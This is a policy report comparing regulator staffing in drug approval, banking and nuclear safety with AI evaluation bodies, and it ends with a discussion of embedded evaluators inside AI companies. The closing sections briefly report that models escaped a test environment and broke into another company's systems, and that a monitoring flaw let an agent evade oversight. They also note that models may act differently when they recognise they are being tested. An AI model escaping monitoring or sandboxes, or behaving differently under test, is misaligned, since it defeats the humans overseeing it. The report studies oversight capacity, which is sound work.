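The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The median time to approval is now 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calls this a direct result of the fee programme in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). But the new staff and the deadlines arrived together, so the fall in review times alone cannot show which mattered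 more.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, a period that includes 15 years before companies began paying fees. Review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

At that rate, the 14-month fall between 1991 and 2001 would correspond to about 420 extra staff. The rate cannot hold indefinitely, since another 360 staff would cut today's 12-month reviews to zero. Other reforms may also have coincided with the hiring. Still, the study is good evidence that the FDA was short of reviewers and that hiring more of them sped up reviews.

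### Deadlines and safety

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, later asked whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe. He, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker studied the approval times of all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They found that many approvals came just before a deadline, and compared those drugs with others approved since the deadlines began.

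| | Approved in the two months before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 97 | 216 |
| Share with serious safety problems later | 14% | 3% |

These figures come from the trade magazine MM+M. Carpenter told Outsourcing-Pharma (*FDA deadlines compromise drug safety*, 2008) that drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times more likely to leave the market over safety concerns and two to seven times more likely to receive a new "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

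Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the FDA disagreed and prepared a rebuttal. Rushing may not explain the later problems, because difficult drugs take longer to review and would tend to reach the deadline and have more problems even if nobody rushed. The numbers are also small, at about 14 drugs in one group and six in the other. But a drug's difficulty does not explain why reviews bunched just before a date that Congress and the FDA chose. The study makes it likely that deadlines affected some decisions, but it does not show how many of the later problems a slower review would have caught.

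By giving a drug more attention earlier, regulators can speed up its development without making it less safe. The FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme offers intensive advice to companies developing promising drugs for serious conditions. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) found that the programme shortened clinical development by 23 percent without affecting the drugs' later safety.

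### The staff cuts of 2025

In 2025 the FDA lost staff through layoffs and unusually high turnover, and a government-wide hiring pause kept it from replacing many of them. Its human drugs programme, which includes generics and field inspectors, shrank 14 percent, from 8,057 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 to 6,929 in fiscal 2026, returning to about its 2023 size, according to the FDA budget request for 2027.

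The FDA had the money to employ more people. The programme's budget rose by 3 percent while its staff shrank, and unspent prescription drug fees grew from $297 million to $414 million during fiscal 2025. The FDA hired only 17 of the 44 people it had promised the industry it would hire that year. Anyone who estimated its capacity from its budget would have missed the staff cuts.

Staff losses had little effect on review times up to September 2025. Median approval times did not change, and the FDA had met its deadline for all 22 of that year's novel-drug applications it had decided, though 47 were still pending. It was missing two of its ten main review goals, in each case because of one late decision in a small category. The FDA performance report attributes these delays partly to staff losses.

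Work with less prominent deadlines suffered more visibly. The FDA postponed a manufacturing workshop after the workshop's speakers and policy staff lost their jobs or left. It completed 55 Sentinel safety analyses against a target of 65 and has lowered the target to 50, although the cuts may not be the reason. Managers who are short of staff are likely to prioritize the reviews that companies pay for, so the share of reviews finished on time is a poor early sign of lost capacity. Any effect on the safety of newly approved drugs would take years to appear.

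### Renewing the fees in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect these fees expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, as it does every five years. In August 2026 the FDA published the terms it negotiated with the industry for 2028 to 2032, and it must send a final version to Congress by 15 January, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) describes the new deal as cheaper than earlier ones, with less hiring. The previous deal included 352 new positions.

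The proposed PDUFA VIII deal would keep the main deadlines but let the FDA extend a review by three months to resolve problems found in a factory inspection. An outside assessor would study why so many applications fail the first time. Separate changes to the law would halve the application fee for companies that run an early trial in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

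When renewal of the fees has run late, the FDA has had to prepare layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the expiry date approached, according to the industry group BIO (2026). An AI body that relied on temporary fees would face the same risk of layoffs, and it might find its evaluators harder to replace. The fee negotiations also give companies a say in how the regulator works, including its deadlines, which is a more direct influence than funding it.

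### Evaluator time for an AI model

The FDA's timesheets allow a rough comparison with the time AI bodies have for each new model. A novel drug takes 196 reviewer-weeks of 40 hours, and another new drug takes 73. For AI, two limits apply:

- the yearly supply: evaluators × share of their time spent on testing before release × 37.5 working weeks ÷ models per year
- the testing window: evaluators × the same share × days of access ÷ 7

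The time available per model is the smaller of the two limits. The second limit assumes that all testers can work on the same model at once.

Most of the inputs are unpublished, so the table uses three sets of assumptions. It assumes that CAISI has 30 evaluators, slightly fewer than the 33 people its budget might pay for, and that UK AISI has 100. The longest testing window, 30 days, is the maximum under the voluntary American framework.

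| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released per year | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Share of evaluators' time spent on testing before release | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Days of access before release | 5 | 14 | 30 |
| CAISSI, evaluator-weeks per model | 5 | 23 | 84 |
| UK AISI, evaluator-weeks per model | 18 | 75 | 281 |

In the middle case, CAISSI could give a model about an eighth of the labour that the FDA gives a novel drug, and UK AISI could give it nearly two-fifths. Across all cases, the share ranges from 3 percent for CAISSI to 143 percent for UK AISI. Much of this range comes from the number of models, which depends on whether a modest update counts as a new model. If most releases are updates, the 73 weeks for a less novel drug is a fairer benchmark, and UK AISI would roughly meet it in the middle case.

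Access can matter more than staff when the window is short. A body would need 46 people working on one model to fit 196 weeks of work into 30 days. With five days it would need about 275, more than either centre is likely to have. If three developers released models in the same month, these numbers would triple.

### Judging evidence and inventing tests

The comparison overstates the AI bodies' capacity, because a week of AI evaluation includes work that drug reviewers don't have to do. A drug reviewer mostly judges evidence that the company has paid for and produced to agreed standards, so the FDA's 7,849 hours exclude the years the company spent on trials. An AI evaluator often has to decide what to measure, build the test, run it and interpret the results. If evaluators spent half their testing time building tests, about 11 of CAISSI's 23 weeks per model would be left for using them.

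However, AI evaluators can reuse a test on many models and automate much of it, whereas each drug needs its own trials. But a test loses value once models get near the maximum score, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The drug industry's standards come partly from the law. Companies run expensive trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. This is the most persuasive reason to consider giving an AI regulator the power to block releases, which could make developers produce similar evidence.

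The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued for this in *Safe before sale* (2023). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models would have to show at several stages, including before release, that their models are safe enough. Regulators would have direct access to the evidence and would keep monitoring the models after release. The 196 weeks would then be a more reasonable guide to staffing, because developers would do more of the testing and regulators would spend more of their time assessing the results.

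Carpenter, who wrote the drug studies, is more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They argue that simply copying it would suit frontier AI badly. The regulated product is hard to define when developers keep changing a model and other companies build on it. Many of the possible harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to, and some could spread beyond the user, whereas a drug trial measures effects on the people who take the drug. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule approval out, and they expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to make it more workable.

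The two positions are closer than they look, because the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal also depends on tests that can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Where such tests are fairly well developed, as they may be for some cyberattack skills, a regulator could require developers to run them and then check the results. But if an approval rule covered harms that nobody yet knows how to measure, officials would have to block or approve models without good evidence. Hiring more reviewers would not solve that problem until someone had developed the tests.

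## Bank regulators: examiners per institution

A bank examiner supervises a whole company for as long as it operates, whereas an FDA reviewer judges one product at a time. A bank can change its loans, trading strategies and software without asking permission for each change, so its supervisors have to monitor it continuously. Frontier AI developers also change their products constantly, and in both industries a few very large firms hold most of the market. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, directly supervises 110 banks that hold almost 82 percent of the banking assets in the countries it covers, according to the European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks’ credit risk needs improvement* (2023).

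Bank supervisors have an advantage over AI evaluators because they can measure a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. No comparable number exists for a model's safety.

### The American average

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Reserve oversees banks' parent companies and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees most other state-chartered banks. The OCC is the easiest to use for a ratio of staff to institutions, because it does little except supervise banks. The FDIC also insures deposits and sells off failed banks, and the Federal Reserve also sets interest rates.

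The OCC had 3,138 employees in 2025, 66 percent of them examiners, and oversaw 1,010 institutions at the end of September that year, according to the annual report reproduced in Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026). That is about 2,070 examiners, or about two per institution.

That average is a poor guide to staffing at large banks. Of the 961 banks in the total (the rest are offices of foreign banks), 695 have less than $1 billion in assets and only 54 have more than $10 billion. If each institution outside those 54 took up one examiner's time, about 1,100 examiners would be left for the 54, or 21 each. Even this figure averages regional lenders with JPMorgan Chase, which has trillions of dollars in assets.

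The largest banks have even larger teams. According to commonly quoted figures, about 70 OCC staff and 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012. That total of about 110 was more than 50 times the OCC's average per institution. Both agencies have since reorganised their teams, so it is only a rough guide to team sizes at giant banks today.

### Resident examination

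The JPMorgan teams were resident examiners, who work full time on one bank and often have desks there. A senior examiner leads each team, and its members specialise in subjects such as lending, trading or computer systems. They meet managers, read internal audits and risk reports, and carry out a planned series of examinations each year. American law entitles them to see the bank's records. UK AISI has no such right, nor do the private evaluators sometimes compared to resident examiners.

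When examiners find a problem, they write to the bank's management or board to say what it must fix. They also rate the bank's overall condition from 1 (best) to 5. The rating system is called CAMELS, after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In September 2025, 93 percent of the OCC's banks had a rating of 1 or 2, according to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*.

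Findings and ratings are confidential, partly because news of a bad rating could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. Confidentiality also makes it easier for banks to be frank with examiners, but it means outsiders can rarely judge the supervisors' work until a bank has failed.

If a bank does not fix a problem, supervisors can move from private letters to formal agreements, then to binding orders and fines. The OCC took 25 formal actions against banks in fiscal 2025: 12 agreements, 11 cease-and-desist orders and two fines totalling $450 million. *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* describes a surcharge for banks with poor ratings (3, 4 or 5), which reflects the extra work of supervising them.

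Even a large team of resident examiners can miss problems in offices where none of them are stationed. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades made by its chief investment office in London, and regulators reportedly had no examiners in that office.

### Europe's joint supervisory teams

Each large bank in the euro area has a joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and national regulators. The ECB decides how much supervision a bank gets based on its size, complexity and risk. It also rotates staff between teams so that they do not grow too close to the bank they oversee, and 48 people changed teams in 2023, according to a 2025 assessment by the International Monetary Fund.

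The ECB spent €689.8 million on supervision in 2025, of which €659 million was for the 110 large banks it supervises directly, according to its annual report (ECB, 2026). Both figures include shared services such as buildings and computing. The average is about €6 million per bank, though the ECB must spend far more on the largest ones.

This understates the labour involved, because much of it comes from national supervisors. They supply more than 85 percent of the leaders and members of on-site inspection teams. They also supply staff for the joint teams, but in 2023 nine of 22 provided fewer than they had promised, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The IMF later put the share that fell short at more than half. The ECB has frozen its headcount since 2023, except for new or expanded tasks.

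An international AI body that borrowed evaluators from national institutes could have the same problem. It would have to plan its tests around staff whose institutes might need them back.

### Thrifts that lost their supervisors

Banking provides good evidence of what happens when supervisors leave, which the nuclear and aviation cases lack. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche 2018) examines American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, one of these banks moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit rather than relocate. Two field supervisors remained for almost 500 thrifts in five states. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

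The move had nothing to do with the health of the thrifts, and the rules they had to follow did not change. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. This method, called difference-in-differences, treats the change in the other districts as an estimate of what would have happened without the loss of staff:

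effect = (change in the Dallas district) − (change in the other districts)

| Outcome in the Dallas district, relative to other districts | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments as a share of assets | Up about 3.5 percentage points on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Growth in assets | 15 to 21 percent faster over about two years |
| Core capital as a share of assets | Down about 1 percentage point |
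| Probability of failure by the early 1990s | Up about 5 percentage points, or 24 more failures |

The thrifts' reported capital rose slightly, because they used accounting devices to hide the decline in core capital. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra failures cost about $5.4 billion, though they call this calculation naive. They took the link between risky assets and failure in other districts and applied it to the extra risk in this one.

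The Texas oil and property boom does not seem to explain the risky lending. The results barely changed when Kandrac and Schlusche left out Texas, and they also found the effect when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, where oil mattered little. Commercial banks in the same district, which had different supervisors, showed no such increase in risk. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same conclusions.

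The study also has some evidence on adding staff. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort. The rise in risky investments stopped when they arrived, even though they did not know the thrifts beforehand.

Most of the people who left were supervisors, who judged whether a thrift was sound and pressed its board to correct problems. Examiners, who checked the books against the rules, worked for a different office. Examinations fell by only 28 percent, although many became visits of less than a day. An AI body with many testers and nobody to act on their results would resemble a thrift district with examiners but no supervisors.

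The experiment was extreme, however, because supervision nearly vanished just after Congress had let thrifts make riskier investments, and when many had little capital to lose. The results make it very likely that having almost no supervisors is dangerous, but we cannot infer from them how much adding ten people to a team of 100 would help.

### Banks that get more attention

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studies the effect of extra supervision by comparing banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, and supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in each. A bank that ranks among the top five in one district might rank much lower in another. The five largest in a district receive 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size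 outside the top five, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016).

Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They grew as fast and were as profitable as the others. Supervision therefore seems to have reduced risk without an obvious cost to the banks.

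Both groups already had working supervision, so the comparison is more useful than the thrift study for a regulator deciding whether to expand. It assumes that ranking high in a district affects a bank only through its supervisors. That may not be quite true, since a prominent local bank could also attract more attention from investors and the press. The study also measures risk rather than failures, which are too rare to compare this way. Because the extra hours went to particular banks, it does not show what would happen if a regulator spread new staff across all banks.

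### Economies of scale

A bank with ten times the assets does not need ten times the examiners. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, in *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, used records of Federal Reserve supervisors' working hours and found that hours rise less than in proportion to a bank's size. A simple way to write this is:

hours = a × size^b, with b between 0 and 1

If b were 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, a bank ten times as large would get about five times the hours. Larger banks would then have fewer supervisors per dollar of assets even if supervisors were equally thorough at every bank.

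Eisenbach and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of economies of scale, which is plausible because one examiner can review a risk system that covers a million loans. But an understaffed regulator that gave its largest banks too little time might show much the same pattern. Eisenbach and colleagues also found that supervisors shift hours between banks in times of stress. If the total number of staff is fixed, a crisis at one bank leaves less time for the others. An AI body would face the same trade-off if it had to investigate an incident at one developer while another was about to release a model.

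### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, held it to stricter standards than smaller banks because of its size.

A Federal Reserve review found that its supervision staff shrank by 3 percent across the system between 2016 and 2022 while banking assets grew by 37 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023). Assets per supervisor therefore rose by about 41 percent. Economies of scale would justify some of this increase, but probably not all of it for a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, which had tripled in size in two years.

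Even so, a shortage of staff is not the best explanation for the failure, because supervisors had found many of the problems. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become, and that they did too little to make it fix the weaknesses they found.

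One reason was a policy change from 2018 to 2021, when the Federal Reserve expected supervisors to gather more evidence before acting. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks. A higher standard of evidence also means that each action takes more hours, so the same number of people can take fewer actions, and a headcount would not show this loss of capacity.

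A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners already had considerable powers but focused too much on matters other than the core financial risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank. The witness did not think tougher supervision or more rules alone would fix the problem. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) made a related recommendation, that guidance should tell supervisors to assess future risks as well as current financial results.

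This case is consistent with the thrift study. The thrifts had almost no supervisors, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to use their authority. More examiners might have spotted the danger sooner, but they would also have added to a list of findings the bank was already failing to resolve. Europe has a milder version of this problem. The IMF found that some of the ECB's most severe findings had stayed unresolved for long periods.

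### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

The OCC's staff has since fallen much faster than the Federal Reserve's did before 2023.

| Fiscal year | OCC staff (FTE) | OCC spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,618 | $1.30 billion |
| 2025 | 3,482 | $1.30 billion |
| 2026 (estimate) | 2,767 | $1.20 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | 2,754 | $1.15 billion |

Staffing fell 24 percent from 2024 to 2026. The 2025 FTE figure is higher than the 3,138 employees in the annual report, probably because FTE includes work by people who left during the year. If examiners still made up 66 percent of the staff in 2026, there would be about 1,830 of them. The OCC's *Examinations* page lists more than 2,000, so either the page is out of date or the agency has cut a larger share of its other jobs.

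The OCC has also reduced examiners' work by dropping fixed examination requirements for community banks and telling them to concentrate on material financial risks. It lowered its fees by 30 percent for banks with up to $40 billion in assets and by 22 percent for larger ones. If the examinations it dropped were of little use, large banks may get about as much attention as before. But the cuts did not follow an improvement in the banks' condition, since the share of banks rated 1 or 2 fell from 96 percent in 2021 to 93 percent in 2025.

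The other agencies are shrinking too. In 2025 the FDIC planned to cut about a fifth of its workforce. In October of that year the Federal Reserve announced it would cut the supervision division at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. That figure excludes staff at the 12 regional Reserve Banks, who do most of the examining.

It is too early to know whether banks will take more risks as a result. In the 1980s the thrifts' investments changed within about two years, but most of the failures came later.

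### Supervisors per AI developer

The table treats each of five frontier developers as a bank. The last row adds support staff, on the assumption that examiners make up 66 percent of all staff, as they do at the OCC.

| Bank used as the model | Staff per developer | Staff for five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average OCC institution, 2025 | 2 | 10 |
| OCC bank with over $10 billion in assets (rough estimate) | 21 | 105 |
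| JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | 110 | 550 |
| JPMorgan Chase, with support staff | 167 | 830 |

UK AISI has at least 100 technical staff, or at least 20 per developer, which is about as many examiners as a fairly large American bank might get. The EU AI Office has 71 enforcement staff, or 14 per developer, and CAISSI's budget might pay for 33 people, or about seven per developer. Giving each developer as many examiners as JPMorgan has would take five to eight times the staff of either the British or the European body, and about 17 times that of CAISSI. At the OCC's 2025 cost of about $374,000 per employee, the 830 people in the last row would cost about $310 million a year.

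These numbers exclude much of the oversight a large bank receives. Outside auditors check its accounts, and its own compliance and risk departments do much of the work that examiners then review. Other agencies enforce consumer and securities law. An AI developer has fewer such checks and does not file anything like a bank's standard financial reports, so its supervisors might have to do more themselves.

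Adjusting for size, however, lowers the estimate. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or one resident examiner for every 2,400. At that rate, a developer with 5,200 employees, a fiftieth as many, would get two examiners. Allowing for economies of scale, with b at its illustrative value of 0.7, would raise the number to seven, which CAISSI could already provide. The case for 110 examiners therefore depends on a developer being as dangerous as a giant bank despite employing far fewer people.

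## Expertise that regulators draw from outside

France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, had about 530 staff in 2023 to oversee 56 power reactors, or roughly nine people per reactor, about half the corrected American figure of 18.4. But most of the people who did ASN's technical analysis worked at IRSN, a separate public institute more than three times ASN's size. IRSN was a technical support organisation, a body outside the regulator that supplies it with analysis, testing or research, and the staff of such bodies are not included in a count of the regulator's payroll.

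### Laboratories and institutes behind nuclear regulators

The NRC buys much of its outside expertise from the Energy Department's national laboratories. It writes a statement of the work it wants, and the laboratory replies with a plan, a price and a list of staff. An NRC project manager then follows progress and spending, and the NRC usually publishes the result in its own series of reports. Some of these relationships have lasted for decades. The NRC's own analysts use MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories maintains to simulate how a reactor core melts, and SAPHIRE, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains to calculate the probability of accidents.

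The same laboratories work for the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, and sometimes for reactor companies, so the NRC has to check for conflicts of interest before it gives them work.

Germany went further and put most of its federal government's reactor expertise in a non-profit company, GRS. It has roughly 400 staff and an income of very roughly €60 million a year, nearly all from contracts, mainly with federal ministries. The federal government owns 46 percent of GRS, Germany's technical inspection companies (the TÜVs) own another 46 percent, and two states own the rest. The TÜVs also advise the state authorities that license reactors and sell inspection services to industry, so GRS's ownership is less clearly separate from industry than a government laboratory's. Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, and GRS now works on dismantling, waste and foreign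 reactors, so the ratio of its staff to German reactors is no longer meaningful.

In the last years before 2025, IRSN had around 1,750 staff and a budget of about €285 million. It supported ASN, did research, monitored radiation in the environment and advised the defence ministry. Support for ASN took a little over €80 million, or about 29 percent of the budget. If staff were divided in the same proportion, about 510 people supported ASN.

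| Staff counted | People | Per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| ASN alone, 2023 | 530 | 9 |
| ASN and the estimated share of IRSN that worked for it | 1,040 | 19 |
| ASN and all of IRSN | 2,280 | 41 |
| The merged authority, 2025 | Just over 2,000 | 35 |

These are commonly quoted figures, and the annual reports have exact ones. The second row is the fairest comparison, although ASN also regulated hospitals and fuel factories, which the American figure of 18.4 excludes.

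### The French merger of 2025

The French government proposed merging the two bodies in February 2023. The National Assembly rejected the merger that spring, but parliament passed a new bill in 2024, and the merged authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025. Some IRSN staff, including experts on defence sites, went elsewhere.

The French government wanted faster decisions because the country plans to build at least six large reactors while extending the lives of old ones. Two bodies had to pass each file back and forth and compete for the same scarce specialists. A single authority could also give the public consistent information in an emergency.

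Opponents, including many IRSN staff, valued the separation between IRSN and ASN. IRSN assessed a problem and published its opinion, and ASN then decided what to do. If ASN was more lenient than the experts advised, anyone could see it. Experts who work for the authority that decides may feel pressure to soften an inconvenient finding, and the public may never learn that they disagreed.

The NRC's experience weakens this objection somewhat, since the NRC has always employed most of its own experts and has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with a decision. The separate published opinion was probably the most important part of the old French system, and a merged body can keep it. The 2024 law requires ASNR to separate the staff who assess a file from those who prepare the decision, and to publish the experts' results. If ASNR still sometimes publishes assessments that conflict with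 its decisions, the merger will have reduced independence only a little.

For anyone counting staff, the merger is a trap. The French regulator's payroll almost quadrupled overnight without anyone hiring an engineer.

### Adding outside work to the count

The simplest method converts contracts into people:

outside FTE = money spent on outside labour ÷ full yearly cost of one person

If the supplier reports hours worked, they are a better measure than headcount. Only work for the regulator counts, so a laboratory team that spends half its year on NRC contracts and half on a reactor company's design adds half its headcount to the total.

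The NRC's budget separates contracts from salaries, but contracts also pay for things like computing, so the total doesn't show how much outside expertise the NRC buys. Suppose the NRC spent $60 million a year at the laboratories and each researcher cost $450,000, including overhead. That would add 133 FTE. Even if all of them worked on operating reactors, the ratio would rise only from 18.4 to 19.8 staff per reactor, whereas counting outside experts doubles the French figure. A comparison based on payroll alone would therefore mostly reflect whether each country's experts work inside or outside the regulator.

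Each number should be listed with who sets the questions and who owns the results. A regulator that sets the questions can find out what it needs for a decision. If it also owns the results, it can check the data, publish them and use them against a company. An institute that chooses its own topics may do better science, but the regulator cannot count on its work when planning.

### Who helps the AI bodies

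CAISI has had help from government laboratories since it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 it set up a task force with the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Defense Department and other agencies to test models for national security risks. This help matters most for nuclear and biological weapons, where the necessary knowledge is often classified. UK AISI can likewise draw on the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and GCHQ. Neither country publishes how many hours these outside experts contribute. Scientists who test models under their own agency's mandate should be counted in that agency's row.

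Grants are harder to convert into staff numbers. The £15 million that UK AISI says it can mobilise would pay for about 50 researchers for three years if all of it went on pay and each cost £100,000 a year. These researchers mostly choose their own questions within a broad theme, and UK AISI cannot assign them to test a model at short notice. Their work adds to the knowledge UK AISI can use, but they should be counted in a separate row for research.

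The clearest AI equivalent of a laboratory contract is the European Commission's 2025 tender, worth about €9 million, for technical help to the EU AI Office on risks from general-purpose models. At €200,000 per specialist per year, that would pay for about 15 specialists over three years, a large addition to a safety unit of just over 40 people.

METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, has a paid contract to advise the office on assessing that risk. UK AISI is one of its donors. The contract work counts as public capacity, just as a laboratory's work for the NRC does. But most of METR's work has no public customer, including its best-known work of 2026, which it did inside AI companies.

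### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which evaluators usually work in a developer's offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. It dates the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One flaw let an agent escape monitoring altogether if someone changed a single setting. The exercise took less than a tenth of one full-time employee's working year.

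The second case was an accident investigation, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the models had done. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had too much material to analyze themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

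In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised "employee-like" access for outside evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, about 13 times CAISSI's 2026 budget, although it may pay for more than evaluators. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said pooled or government money would be a better way to fund such work.

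On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares the METR employees to resident bank examiners.

OpenAI followed a month later with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These are narrower:

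| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication and redaction | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; similar to internal risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can redact set categories and decides what falls within them | METR's donors; METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free model access |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests of new models and safeguards | No agreed standard for what it must report | Anthropic |
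| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unknown |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitoring is planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information | METR's donors |
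| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models that only OpenAI uses | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication | Unknown |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides whether to grant any extra requests they make. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. But according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo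 establishes it independently.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but the access falls some way short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised.

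So far, deeper access has not let the public see more of the evidence. Early in 2026 METR examined the risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November METR published a much closer look at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the material could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take more of them on trust.

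### Are these evaluators public capacity?

One argument for counting them is that METR had access inside Anthropic that no public body is known to have matched, and used it to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. Governments can read that finding for free. METR also employs people whom public bodies struggle to hire, and it does not depend on Anthropic's money.

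Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no for three reasons: METR is too close to the company, has too few people, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. The first reason rests partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership, so a team of six at one company takes up about a fifth of them. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to continue also has a reason to be careful about what it writes, even if nobody threatens it.

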